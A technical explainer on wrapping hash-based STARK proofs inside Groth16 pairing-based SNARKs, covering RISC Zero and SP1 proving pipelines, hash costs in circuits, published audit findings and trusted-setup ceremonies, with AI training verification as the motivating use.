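# Wrapping STARK proofs inside pairing-based SNARKs, and what it means for proofs about AI training

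## Background: two families of proof and the reason for combining them

Proof wrapping is a cryptographic technique for shrinking a proof that a computer program ran correctly. Software first produces a large proof whose security depends on hash functions. A second proof system, built on elliptic curves, then produces a proof, a few hundred bytes long, that the large proof passes its check. The technique developed around blockchains, where users pay for each byte and each arithmetic step of a check. The same software can prove claims about how a company trained an AI model.

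A developer might claim to have trained a model on a particular dataset, with certain filters and a fixed number of training steps. Outsiders can't rerun the training to check, because the weights and the data are secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list ways such a claim can be false without anyone noticing. A fine-tuning service may skip part of a customer's data or change the agreed settings, and a training pipeline may leave out a promised privacy step. Special hardware can attest to a computation, but then outsiders have to trust the chip's vendor. Replaying a few saved checkpoints takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance. A cryptographic proof doesn't rely on a vendor or a sample of checkpoints, and anyone can check it.

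### What the proof has to do

Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, introduces the main terms with a password example. Alice picks a random password x and publishes z = h(x), where h is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Later she wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published z. Her *statement* is that she knows an x with h(x) = z. The value z is public, and x is her *private input*, or witness. If she sent x to Bob, he could check it, but he could then impersonate her.

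A good proof system lets Alice convince Bob whenever she does know x. It also has *soundness*, meaning that a cheat cannot get a false statement accepted, and *zero knowledge*, meaning that Bob learns nothing about x beyond the truth of the statement. Plain soundness is too weak for passwords, because some x that hashes to z may well exist whether or not Alice knows it. Cryptographers therefore ask for *knowledge soundness*. Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* defines it by requiring that, for any prover that produces an accepted proof, there is an algorithm, called an extractor, that can compute the witness from that prover's internal state. A developer who has published a hash of a dataset needs the same property, because the developer claims to hold the dataset and to have trained on it, not just that some dataset fits the hash.

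One hash takes almost no time to compute. Suppose instead that z comes from hashing x a billion times. Even if Alice gave Bob x, he would have to repeat all billion steps to check z. Training an AI model takes many times more steps than that. A *succinct* proof is short, and checking it takes far less work than the computation itself.

Succinct proofs offer a weaker guarantee of soundness. Thaler separates proofs in the strict sense from *arguments*, where false statements can have "proofs" that the verifier accepts, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power. The systems in this field are arguments, so their soundness always depends on how much computing power a cheating prover has. Engineers measure this soundness in bits. In StarkWare's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARKs*, 96 bits means that an attacker's running time divided by the chance of success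 is at least 2⁹⁶, so an attacker who runs for 2⁸⁶ steps succeeds with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

A short, single-message argument of this kind is usually called a SNARK, for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Taken literally, the term covers hash-based systems too, but in discussions of wrapping it nearly always means the pairing-based kind, and the hash-based kind is called a STARK.

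### STARKs: a table, a tree of hashes and spot checks

Both families turn a computation into equations over a *finite field*, such as the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Field arithmetic is exact, with no rounding, and we can test with high confidence whether two polynomials over a large field are equal by comparing them at a random point. This works because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If a prover falsely claims that two polynomials of degree about a million (2²⁰) are equal, a check at one random point from a field of 2¹²⁸ elements will miss the error with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

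To keep the proof short, the prover sends a *polynomial commitment* instead of a polynomial with a million coefficients. The commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes the polynomial and can later be opened by the prover at chosen points. Hash-based systems build the fingerprint from a *Merkle tree*. The prover hashes each entry of a long table, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs to the table, the prover reveals the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level up to the root.

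Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues built the first working STARK ("scalable transparent argument of knowledge"), described in *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (2018). Their demonstration let a police force prove that a presidential candidate's DNA profile was absent from its forensic database, without revealing the profile or the database. RISC Zero's *Proof System Sequence Diagram and Spec* describes the steps of a present-day prover. For a toy program that repeatedly squares a number, the steps are as follows.

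1. The prover writes down every intermediate value as a column a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The rule is that each entry is the square of the one before. A real processor needs many columns and many rules.
2. It finds the polynomial P that passes through the column, so that P(ωⁱ) = aᵢ, where the powers of a fixed field element ω serve as row labels. It evaluates P on a larger set of points, puts the values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
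3. It forms C(x) = P(ωx) − P(x)². If every squaring was right, C is zero at every row label except perhaps the last. Then C is an exact multiple of the known polynomial Z that vanishes at those labels, and the quotient V = C/Z is itself a polynomial. The prover commits to V as well.
4. A random point z arrives. The prover sends P(z), P(ωz) and V(z), and the verifier checks that P(ωz) − P(z)² = V(z)·Z(z).
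5. FRI, a sub-protocol of random spot checks on the trees, confirms that the committed tables hold values of low-degree polynomials consistent with those answers.

A single wrong squaring in the column makes the division in step 3 fail, and then no V of the permitted degree satisfies the equation at more than a few points. RISC Zero's prover also adds random noise at the end of the private columns to make the proof zero-knowledge.

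The prover must commit to its tables before z is chosen, or it could tailor them to z. In a live exchange, the verifier would pick z. The *Fiat–Shamir* transformation removes the exchange by having the prover compute z as a hash of its commitments, so changing a table also changes z. The security analysis treats the hash as a truly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

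A STARK's size follows from its Merkle trees. In a tree with 2²⁰ leaves, each opened entry needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, so a hundred openings take 64 kilobytes. Published figures are roughly similar. Horizen Labs' *The Best of Both Worlds*, a 2023 company post, gives 50 to 130 kilobytes for Plonky2, and Nomos' *Risc0*, a blockchain project's technical note, gives about 217 kilobytes for RISC Zero.

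### Pairing-based SNARKs: one check on hidden numbers

Points on an elliptic curve can be added together. Computing nG from a base point G and a number n is easy, but recovering n from nG is infeasible for an ordinary computer. A point therefore hides a number while still allowing addition, since aG + bG = (a + b)G. Addition alone cannot multiply two hidden numbers, but a *pairing* allows one multiplication. A pairing is a map e that takes a point from each of two groups, with base points G and H, and satisfies e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab). Someone who sees only aG, bH and cG can test whether ab = c by comparing e(aG, bH) with e(cG, H).

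The equations of a whole computation can be combined into a single polynomial identity, much like the one in the squaring example, so the check needs little more than one multiplication. Pairing-based systems test that identity at one secret point, so they need no Merkle tree or sampling. Someone picks the point before any proofs are made and publishes curve points that hide its powers and related values. The prover combines these curve points into a proof without learning the secret point.

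The proofs are sound only if the point stays secret, because a prover who knew it could make a false identity hold at that point alone. These systems therefore need a *trusted setup*, a ceremony that generates the public parameters from secret numbers and then destroys the numbers. Succinct, the company behind the SP1 proving system, uses the field's term for these numbers, "toxic waste", in its *Security Model* and notes that at least one participant must have destroyed theirs.

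Groth's 2016 construction, now known as Groth16, reduced the proof to three curve points, which the verifier checks with one equation and three pairings. Groth also proved that a proof of this type cannot consist of a single point. To keep the proof small, he took what he calls an "aggressive stance" on security, proving soundness only against attackers who use the standard group and pairing operations, not against those who exploit some special structure of the curve. Each circuit, meaning each fixed set of equations, needs its own setup.

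### How the two compare

The clearest difference is proof size. Succinct's *Proof Types* puts a Groth16 proof at about 260 bytes, and Nomos gives 128, the size of its three points in compressed form. Proving times are harder to compare. In *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues ran one long search program through several provers on a 32-core server. Their STARK was at least ten times as fast as the pairing-based library libSNARK, though the test covered only that program and used 2017 code. Horizen Labs says that Groth16 proving takes 50 to 100 times as long as Plonky2 proving. The gap can disappear for small statements. *zk-DEAP* (2026), a protocol for adding up private data, needed about 80 milliseconds per proof with a SNARK and 73 with a STARK. The STARK proof was about twelve times larger but took just over 1 millisecond to verify, against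 nearly 10 for the SNARK, so a shorter proof isn't always faster to verify on an ordinary computer.

| | STARK | Groth16 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proof size | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | 128 to about 260 bytes |
| Prover cost | Lower on long computations | Higher on long computations; similar on some small ones |
| Setup | None | One ceremony per circuit |
| Assumptions | Collision-resistant hash; random oracle model; in some systems a conjecture about the best attack | Hard problems on pairing-friendly curves; at least one honest participant in the ceremony |
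| Quantum exposure | No known quantum attack breaks it | A large quantum computer could forge proofs |

Products differ on the conjecture in the table. RISC Zero assumes that the best known attack on a STARK is the best possible one, while Succinct says that the current version of SP1 relies on proven theorems instead.

### Zero-knowledge virtual machines and the wrapper

Writing a separate set of equations for every program is slow and easy to get wrong. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, instead uses one set of equations that describes a processor. RISC Zero describes its zkVM as a virtual machine that runs code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and produces proofs of the code it executes. A programmer writes ordinary Rust, compiles and runs it, and receives the output with a proof. Despite the name, not every zkVM proof is zero-knowledge.

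The makers of these machines had good reason to use hash-based proofs for the heavy work. A long run fills an enormous table, so the prover's speed determines which runs are practical to prove, and that speed depends heavily on field size. Xia and colleagues put field elements at about 256 bits in elliptic-curve systems and 31 to 64 bits in recent hash-based ones. On 32-bit hardware, schoolbook multiplication of two 256-bit numbers takes 64 small multiplications before the reduction modulo the prime, while a 31-bit product takes one. Hash-based systems can use the small field because they draw their random test points from a larger field built on top of it, or repeat the test.

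The other reason is the setup. According to the technical specification of Anoma, a blockchain project, Groth16 suits one fixed program but is a poor fit for proving many different ones, since each circuit needs a ceremony. Ben-Sasson and colleagues had also warned that a setup discourages upgrades, so projects that depend on one tend to save up changes and release them all at once, which adds further risks.

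The customers of zkVMs were mostly blockchains, which have tighter limits on checking proofs than laptops and servers do. RISC Zero uses Groth16 proofs to publish to "limited-memory environments like blockchains", according to its *Trusted Setup Ceremony*. Ethereum charges for computation and data in units of *gas*, and Succinct puts the cost of checking a Groth16 proof there at roughly 270,000 gas.

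The solution was to combine the two families by a method that Thaler calls proof composition. A fast *inner* system proves the long computation. Its verifier is a short program, so even a slow *outer* system can feasibly prove that the verifier accepted the inner proof. The recipient gets only the outer proof. In a zkVM, the inner proof is a STARK, which the software first reduces to a constant size in several stages. Groth16 then proves that the STARK verifier, a fixed program, accepted the reduced proof.

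Composition can make a proof zero-knowledge as well as shorter. If the outer system is zero-knowledge, the combination is too, even if the inner system is not. Succinct says that SP1's individual STARK proofs are not currently zero-knowledge but that its Groth16 wrapper is. RISC Zero designs its STARKs to hide all inputs but, according to its *Cryptographic Security Model*, has not written out a mathematical proof that they do. Hiding inputs could matter more than proof size to a developer with secret weights. In both systems, whoever runs the prover still sees all the data.

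In exchange, the recipient has to rely on a second assumption. The hash-based argument still has to be sound, because anyone who could forge an inner proof could have it wrapped normally. The pairing-based argument and its ceremony also have to hold, because anyone who could forge the outer proof would not need an inner proof, which the recipient never sees. This weakens security little against ordinary computers. In its security table, RISC Zero rates its main STARK prover at 96 bits and its wrapper at 99 or more. The table also lists its two STARK provers as quantum safe and the wrapper as not quantum safe.

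## How a zkVM shrinks its proof in stages

A Groth16 wrapper handles one fixed circuit, so every STARK that reaches it must have the same size and layout. Because program runs vary enormously in length, a zkVM first does several rounds of hash-based proving. It splits a long run into pieces small enough to prove, proves each one, and merges the proofs into one STARK of constant size. A last round replaces that STARK with one that uses a hash function suited to the wrapper.

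### RISC Zero's pipeline

A Rust program might read a private file, output the file's hash and run for ten million processor cycles. RISC Zero's software first executes the program and records the run in a table. RISC Zero's *STARK by Hand* explains that the data columns hold the processor's registers, the program counter (the address of the current instruction) and details of how the processor decoded each instruction.

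One STARK for the whole table would need too much memory. In benchmarks that RISC Zero (2023) ran on an M1 MacBook, proving 32,000 cycles took 1.4 seconds and 234 megabytes, and proving 2 million cycles took 50 seconds and 15 gigabytes. Memory use doubled each time the length of the run doubled, so ten million cycles would have needed more than 70 gigabytes. The software avoids this by cutting the run into *segments* of about a million cycles each, which makes ten segments in the example. RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes what happens to these segments.

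1. The prover makes a STARK for each segment. In the 2023 benchmarks, the size of this proof ranged from 201 kilobytes for 32,000 cycles to 298 kilobytes for 2 million. Ten segments of a million cycles would give about 2.7 megabytes of proofs.
2. A program called *lift* verifies each segment's STARK and proves that it did so. The new STARK is about 200 kilobytes and takes the same time to check however long the segment was.
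3. *Join* verifies two lifted STARKs and produces one that covers both. Nine joins turn ten proofs into one, which is again about 200 kilobytes. This is the inner proof.
4. *identity_p254* verifies the inner proof and produces another STARK for the same claim. The new one uses Poseidon254, a hash function that works on 254-bit numbers.
5. A Groth16 prover shows that the STARK from step 4 passes its check. Its output is three curve points, or 256 bytes without compression.

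Our ten segments therefore require 30 STARKs (ten segment proofs, ten lifts, nine joins and one identity_p254) and a single Groth16 proof. Lift, join and identity_p254 run on a *recursion circuit*, which resembles the circuit for the RISC-V processor but has fewer columns and an instruction set designed for cryptography. The Groth16 step needs different software. RISC Zero's library for it, described in docs.rs' *Crate risc0_groth16*, runs the prover in a Docker container and requires an x86 processor.

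The recursion circuit also runs a program called *resolve*, which lets one proof build on another. A program can assume that a claim is true, and *resolve* later checks the proof of that claim and removes the assumption. A developer could use this to prove the filtering of a dataset separately from the training on that dataset.

### SP1's pipeline

SP1 calls the pieces of a run *shards*. According to L2BEAT, a site that reviews blockchain scaling systems, the current version, Hypercube (version 6), uses shards of about four million (2²²) steps. At that size, the example program would need about three shards. In SP1's default *core* mode, the prover stops after this stage and gives the user a list of STARKs whose total size grows with the length of the run.

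A shard's STARK proves only that one stretch of execution followed the processor's rules. A dishonest prover could leave out a shard or splice in one from a run on different data. The verifier in SP1's published code (docs.rs, *sp1-prover 6.1.0*) prevents this by comparing the shards' public values. The first shard must start at the program's declared entry point, each later shard must start at the instruction where the previous one stopped, and the last must end at a special halt address. Clock readings, memory address ranges and the hash of the program's output must also agree from one shard to the next.

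In *compressed* mode, the prover then merges the shards' proofs. The shards' tables can have different shapes, so it first *normalises* the proofs, much as lift does for RISC Zero. It then merges them in batches of three or four until one STARK of constant size remains. *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems*, published by Starknet, whose own provers compete with both products, puts an unwrapped SP1 proof at about 1.3 megabytes and a RISC Zero proof at 223 kilobytes. As the benchmark program grew 128-fold, the time to check SP1's proof stayed between 83 and 108 milliseconds, and RISC Zero's between 10 and 24.

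The stage after compression, called *shrink*, uses more prover time to produce a smaller proof. A STARK prover evaluates its polynomials on more points than the table has rows, and the ratio of points to rows is the *blow-up factor*. A larger factor means more hashing for the prover, but it also spreads any error over more of the points, so the verifier needs fewer random spot checks, or *queries*. Early stages have to keep the factor low because their tables are huge, but by the shrink stage the table is small enough for the prover to use a higher one. Polygon's *Proving architecture*, from a blockchain project that proves batches of transactions, describes the same tradeoff. Its first STARK proof is large because it has many polynomials and a low blow-up factor, and the next stage reduces the number of polynomials so that the factor can rise.

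An older SP1 release shows how much the number of queries can fall between stages. In docs.rs' *sp1-prover 1.1.0*, the equations have a maximum degree of 3 in the compress stage, 9 in shrink and 17 in the final STARK. Equations of degree d need a blow-up factor of at least d − 1, so the minimum factors are 2, 8 and 16. For SP1 Turbo, the version before Hypercube, Succinct sets the number of queries at 100 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the blow-up factor. With these minimum factors, that formula gives 100 queries for compress, 33 for shrink and 25 for the final STARK.

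SP1's last two stages are *wrap*, which does the same job as identity_p254, and the pairing-based proof itself. The docs.rs page *Crate sp1_prover* describes wrap as moving the proof into a "SNARK-friendly field". In the version 6 code, wrap uses a different cryptographic configuration from the one shared by the core, compress and shrink verifiers.

| Task | RISC Zero | SP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove pieces of the run | One STARK per segment | One STARK per shard (core) |
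| Give the proofs a common form | Lift | Normalise |
| Merge them | Join, two at a time | Compress, three or four at a time |
| Reduce the size further | No separate stage | Shrink |
| Change the hash function | identity_p254 | Wrap |
| Make the pairing-based proof | Groth16 | Groth16 or PLONK |

Both pipelines depend on an assumption about nested proofs. The usual security theorems treat the hash as a random oracle, which is an idealisation, but a circuit that checks a STARK has to compute a real hash function, so the theorems don't directly cover a proof about a proof. Succinct assumes that security doesn't fall as the nesting gets deeper, and calls this assumption widely accepted.

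### Why the last STARK uses a different hash

A Groth16 circuit consists of *constraints*. In the format that RISC Zero uses, each constraint requires the product of two weighted sums of hidden numbers to equal a third weighted sum. Each multiplication therefore needs one constraint, while additions add almost no work. The prover's work grows with the number of constraints. All the numbers belong to a single field, whose modulus is a 254-bit prime for the BN254 curve.

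STARK provers use much smaller numbers. SP1's current field, KoalaBear, has the 31-bit prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1. Suppose the outer circuit multiplies a and b modulo p. The product ab has at most 62 bits, so it fits in a 254-bit number, but the circuit still has to reduce it. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that ab = qp + r. It also checks that q and r are small, because otherwise a dishonest prover could choose almost any r and solve for a matching q in the 254-bit field. Checking a number's size bit by bit takes about one constraint per bit. One multiplication modulo p therefore takes more than 60 constraints, compared with one for a multiplication in the circuit's own field.

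Hashing multiplies this cost, because most of a STARK verifier's work is recomputing paths through Merkle trees. A rough count for one tree is

constraints ≈ queries × tree depth × constraints per hash.

Assuming 25 queries, as in the older final STARK, and a tree 22 levels deep, the verifier recomputes 25 × 22 = 550 hashes. The depth matches the limit of 2²² rows that docs.rs' *sp1-prover 6.2.3* sets for first-stage tables. The final STARK's table may well be smaller, though a blow-up factor of 16 adds four levels to its tree. The total work also depends on which hash the STARK uses.

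- SP1's ordinary hash is Poseidon2 over KoalaBear. It works on 16 field elements at once. Succinct's parameters have eight rounds that cube all 16 elements and 20 rounds that cube only one, which makes 8 × 16 + 20 = 148 cubes. The cube of a 31-bit number has up to 93 bits. Computing it takes two constraints, and reducing it takes about 93 more for the size checks. One hash therefore costs at least 148 × 95, or about 14,000 constraints.
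- Poseidon2 can also run directly over the BN254 field. An SP1 version 5 page on docs.rs lists round constants for a variant that appears to work on three elements. The usual settings for that width have eight rounds that raise all three elements to the fifth power and 56 rounds that do so for one, or 80 fifth powers in total. Each takes three multiplications and needs no reduction, so a hash costs about 240 constraints.
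- SHA-256 works on individual bits, which a circuit has to handle separately. Typical implementations need roughly 27,000 constraints for each block of input.

| Hash in the last STARK | Constraints per hash | Constraints for 550 hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon2 over BN254 | 240 | 132,000 |
| Poseidon2 over KoalaBear | At least 14,000 | At least 7.7 million |
| SHA-256 | About 27,000 | About 15 million |

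A real verifier needs more hashes than this because a STARK has several trees and FRI adds a smaller one for each round. These multiply every row by the same factor, so SP1's ordinary hash still needs about 58 times as many constraints as the BN254 hash.

The number of queries also depends on how cautiously designers assess security. Under the conjecture behind Turbo's formula, each query at a blow-up factor of 2 adds one bit of security. According to a comment in docs.rs' *slop-primitives 6.2.3*, a library that SP1 uses, 84 queries plus 16 bits of "grinding" therefore give 100 bits. Grinding is a small computational puzzle that adds computation to each forgery attempt. The library defaults to 94 queries because its programmers added a margin after new research weakened the conjecture.

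The theorems behind SP1 Hypercube apply in the unique-decoding regime. LambdaClass' *A sharper look at FRI* gives its limit as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is 1 divided by the blow-up factor. At a factor of 16, we can count on a false table differing from every valid one in only about 47% of places. Each query then misses the error 53% of the time and adds 0.91 bits of security, compared with 4 under the conjecture. With 16 bits of grinding, 100 bits of security would take about 92 queries. That would raise the BN254 count for one tree to about 490,000 constraints and the KoalaBear count to 28 million, so changing the hash would avoid even more constraints under this more cautious analysis. L2BEAT puts the proven security of the whole of SP1 Hypercube at 98 bits.

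A prover could use the BN254 hash from the start, but this would be slow because the earlier stages build much larger trees and a hash on 254-bit numbers takes an ordinary processor far longer to compute. The wrap stage avoids most of that extra computation by using both hashes. Its circuit verifies a STARK that uses the 31-bit hash, which takes little computation in a 31-bit field. Its prover uses the 254-bit hash to commit to the wrap stage's own table, which is fairly small and the only one that needs that hash.

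In SP1, "SNARK-friendly field" describes the hash better than it describes the table. The older code names the last stage's configuration BabyBearPoseidon2Outer, after the 31-bit BabyBear field, and the current outer circuit still has to check KoalaBear numbers.

### A missing equation in the outer circuit

Those checks are easy to get wrong. Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) describes a public audit contest in September and October 2025, in which independent researchers searched pre-release SP1 code for flaws in return for bounties. They found eight vulnerabilities, and the only one rated high severity was in the outer circuit's size check.

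The check splits a number into a lower part of 24 bits and an upper part of 7 bits. This suits KoalaBear because p − 1 = 127 × 2²⁴. A number is in range if its upper part is below 127, or if its upper part is 127 and its lower part is zero. The prover supplies both parts, and the circuit confirmed that they were small enough but had no equation linking them to the original number. A dishonest prover could therefore submit an out-of-range number with two unrelated but acceptable parts, and the check would pass. Unless a later step constrained the number, the circuit would continue with an invalid value.

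Code4rena recommended adding the equation value = upper part × 2²⁴ + lower part, which another function in the same file already included. Such an omission can allow someone to prove a false statement even when the STARK and Groth16 are both secure as designs, so a wrapper brings a risk of programming errors in addition to its cryptographic assumptions.

### What comes out: bytes, gas and proving time

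Succinct also documents a proof made with PLONK, a pairing-based system whose setup can serve many circuits. A PLONK proof is about 868 bytes and takes about 300,000 gas to verify, compared with about 260 bytes and 270,000 gas for Groth16. Making the PLONK proof adds about a minute and a half to the time for a compressed proof. Succinct says PLONK takes three to four times as much work to prove as Groth16, which suggests that Groth16 adds less than half a minute. For long runs, the compress stage takes most of the time with either system.

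The Groth16 size of 260 bytes is out of date. It consists of two points of 64 bytes each, a third of 128 bytes, and a 4-byte prefix that SP1 adds to identify the verification key. The verifier in *sp1-verifier 6.2.1* on docs.rs requires three more 32-byte fields between the prefix and the points, so a current proof takes 356 bytes. If PLONK proofs have gained the same fields, they now take 964 bytes.

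The new fields are among the five public inputs to the outer circuit:

- a hash of the program's verification key, which identifies the program that ran;
- a hash of the program's public output;
- an exit code, which shows whether the program finished normally;
- a "vk_root", which fixes the list of permitted recursion programs;
- a nonce, an extra number attached to the proof.

The verifier already knows the program and its output, so the proof itself carries only the exit code, vk_root and nonce.

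Soundness depends on checking the vk_root. The outer circuit establishes that a recursion program accepted some earlier proofs, but this is worthless if a cheating prover wrote that program and left out its checks. Code4rena's researchers found that one of SP1's verifiers read the vk_root from the proof without comparing it with the genuine one. A cheating prover could have built a new list of recursion programs, included a faulty one and produced a wrapped proof that passed. SP1 version 6.2.1 rejects any proof whose vk_root doesn't match a built-in constant. RISC Zero has a similar list, called a control root. According to a copy of its documentation, RISC Zero can update its recursion programs without a new trusted setup.

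The extra inputs probably raise the gas cost too. For each public input, a Groth16 verifier performs one multiplication and one addition on the curve, which together cost 6,150 gas at the prices Ethereum set in 2019. Three more inputs would therefore add about 18,000 gas, and their 96 bytes of data would add up to about 1,500 more. If Succinct's figure of 270,000 gas predates the change, the current cost is closer to 290,000. The page with that figure seems to describe an earlier version, because it mentions a setup by Succinct's own team, while the company's security page lists 18 contributors from several organisations.

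Polygon also makes its last STARK with a hash over the BN254 field, which it calls BN128, but it then produces a proof with FFLONK, a relative of PLONK, instead of Groth16, which it used previously. Before this last step, it hashes all 11 public inputs into one number, so the outer verifier processes only one input and the circuit does the extra hashing.

### The wrapper as a source of zero knowledge

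In SP1, the pairing-based step also hides the private inputs. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* to show that they had an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography without publishing the circuit. They ran a simulator of the secret circuit inside SP1. The run took billions of cycles, which SP1 divided into shards and compressed into one STARK. They wrapped that STARK in Groth16 instead of publishing it directly because SP1's STARKs weren't zero-knowledge.

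*Chosen-Instance Attack* (Mohnblatt, 2024) describes how succinct proofs without this property leak information. A STARK contains hashes and selected entries from tables that the prover filled partly with private data. Suppose an observer suspects that the private file in the earlier example is one of a thousand candidates. If the prover adds no randomness, the observer can run the same prover on each candidate and see which one reproduces the published proof. Recursion doesn't prevent this, since every later STARK still depends on the original input.

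Groth16 stops the attack because the whole STARK is a private input to the outer circuit. The prover mixes fresh random numbers into the three curve points, so wrapping the same STARK twice gives two different proofs. The recipient learns the public inputs and that a valid STARK exists.

This division of labour hasn't changed with version 6, according to Succinct's security page as of late November 2026. The page lists no exception for compressed proofs. SP1's library can check compressed proofs directly, as docs.rs' *sp1-verifier 6.4.0* shows. A developer could therefore avoid pairings by publishing a compressed proof, but would lose the guarantee that the weights and data stay hidden.

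RISC Zero users are better off because the company designs its STARKs to hide inputs without a wrapper, though it still has no written proof that they do.

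## What the Groth16 check verifies and what its setup adds

The recipient of a wrapped proof gets three curve points and a few public inputs, and tests them with one equation. The equation also contains four fixed points from a trusted setup. Anyone who knows how two of these points relate can make the equation hold for a false statement. In February 2026, outsiders were able to empty the contracts of two blockchain projects this way because the developers had never finished their setups.

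### From a circuit to one polynomial identity

A small circuit shows how the equation arises. Suppose a prover claims to know a number whose fourth power is 81. The 81 is public, while the number, 3, and its square, 9, are private. Two constraints, 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81, describe the computation.

We number the constraints 1 and 2 and find polynomials that take the right values at those two points:

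- U(X) = 6X − 3 gives the left-hand factors, 3 and 9.
- V(X) = 6X − 3 gives the right-hand factors, also 3 and 9.
- W(X) = 72X − 63 gives the products, 9 and 81.

Both constraints hold exactly when U·V − W is zero at X = 1 and X = 2, which makes it a multiple of t(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2). Here U·V − W comes to 36X² − 108X + 72, or 36·t(X). In general, the prover needs a quotient polynomial h with

U(X)·V(X) = W(X) + h(X)·t(X).

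A prover who claimed 82 would need W(X) = 73X − 64. Then U·V − W equals −1 at X = 2, so no polynomial h satisfies the identity.

STARKs rely on the same kind of division, but Groth16 tests it at the setup's secret point, τ. According to RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Security*, the company used a parameter file with 2²³ powers of τ, enough for about 8 million constraints. Both sides of the identity then have degree below 2²⁴, and a false identity would hold at a random τ with probability at most about 2⁻²³⁰.

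### How three points prove the identity

Each value aᵢ in the computation adds aᵢuᵢ to U, aᵢvᵢ to V and aᵢwᵢ to W, where uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ are fixed polynomials that depend only on the circuit. For example, the public value 81 appears only in W, where it multiplies X − 1, which is 0 at constraint 1 and 1 at constraint 2.

The setup involves four more secret numbers: α, β, γ and δ. Leaving aside some randomness that the prover adds for privacy, two of the proof's points hide the numbers

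A = α + U(τ) and B = β + V(τ).

We can multiply these out and use the identity to replace U·V:

A·B = αβ + [βU(τ) + αV(τ) + W(τ)] + h(τ)·t(τ).

The bracket is a sum with one share for every value in the computation, namely aᵢ(βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ)). The verifier knows the public values and can add up their shares, which we write as I·γ. The prover adds up the private shares and h(τ)·t(τ), divides the total by δ and puts the result in the third point, C. That gives

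A·B = αβ + I·γ + C·δ.

Nobody can do this arithmetic directly, because curve points hide the numbers. A pairing multiplies two hidden numbers, though, and multiplying the results of several pairings adds the hidden products. The verifier therefore checks

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(I, γ) · e(C, δ),

where each letter now stands for the curve point that hides the number. With τ = 5, α = 2, β = 3, γ = 9 and δ = 10, the toy circuit gives these values:

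| Term | What it covers | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| e(A, B) | The whole computation, as the prover encodes it | 29 × 30 = 870 |
| e(α, β) | A constant from the setup | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| e(I, γ) | The public inputs, as the verifier encodes them | 36 × 9 = 324 |
| e(C, δ) | The private values and the quotient h | 54 × 10 = 540 |

The last three add up to 870. In a real system all these numbers are up to 254 bits long, and nobody should know the secret ones.

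zkSecurity's *Groth16, Intuitively*, an explainer from a firm that audits proof systems, compares the setup's published points to a box of Lego. A prover can add multiples of the pieces together, but can't split a piece or multiply two of them. This picture explains why each secret number is there.

The constant αβ can balance only if A contains α and B contains β. The product A·B then also contains βU(τ) and αV(τ), which only the ready-made shares on the other side can match. Each share combines uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ for a single value, so a cheating prover can't use 3 for a value in the left-hand factor and 4 for the same value in the right-hand factor.

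γ and δ keep the public and private values apart. The setup divides the public shares by γ and the private shares by δ. If a prover slipped a public share into C, the equation would multiply it by δ instead of γ, leaving a factor of δ/γ that no other piece cancels. The prover therefore can't use C to alter the public inputs.

To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover picks random numbers r and s, adds rδ to A and sδ to B, and adds As + Br − rsδ to C so the verification equation still holds. A and B are then uniformly random, and C is the only value that satisfies the equation for that A and B, so the three points reveal nothing about the private values.

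### Where the 256 bytes come from

On the BN254 curve, a coordinate is a number below a 254-bit prime, which takes 32 bytes. A and C belong to one of the curve's two groups, where a point has two coordinates and takes 64 bytes. B must come from the other group, because a pairing takes one point from each. Each coordinate in that group consists of two numbers, so B takes 128 bytes, and the whole proof takes 64 + 128 + 64 = 256 bytes.

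Compressing the points halves the proof's size. The curve equation allows only two vertical coordinates for any horizontal one, so the prover can send the horizontal coordinate and one bit to pick between them. Ethereum verifiers usually take uncompressed points because Ethereum's built-in curve operations need both coordinates.

The verification key holds one fixed point for each public input and one for the constant 1. To compute I, the verifier multiplies each point by its input and adds the results. On Ethereum, it then moves e(A, B) to the other side of the equation and checks whether the product of four pairings equals 1. This pairing check takes 45,000 gas plus 34,000 per pairing, or 181,000 gas in total, about two thirds of Succinct's estimate for the whole Groth16 check.

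### A setup in two phases

*Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues) analyses the setup procedure that most Groth16 projects use. Phase 1, often called "powers of tau", produces points that hide α, β and the powers of τ. Any circuit up to a given size can use these points. Phase 2 produces the points that depend on δ, and each circuit needs its own. The version in common use sets γ to 1, so the point for γ is the group's standard base point.

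A ceremony runs as follows.

1. Phase 1 starts from public default parameters, with every secret number equal to 1.
2. A participant picks random factors for α, β and τ, multiplies them into the existing points, and publishes the new points with a proof of knowing the factors. The participant then deletes the factors, and the next one takes over.
3. When phase 1 ends, anyone can compute the starting points for a particular circuit from its public output. At this stage δ is still 1.
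4. Participants repeat step 2 for δ alone.

If three participants contribute the factors 4, 7 and 11 to δ, the final value is 308. Computing it requires all three factors, so it stays secret if even one participant deletes theirs. Kohlweiss and colleagues require one honest participant in each phase, because a leak of the secrets from either phase is enough to forge proofs. For example, suppose a cheat in the toy circuit claimed 82 and knew that τ = 5. At that point, U·V − W = 729 − 301 = 428 and t(5) = 12, so setting h to 428/12 makes the identity hold there. In a finite field, that division always works.

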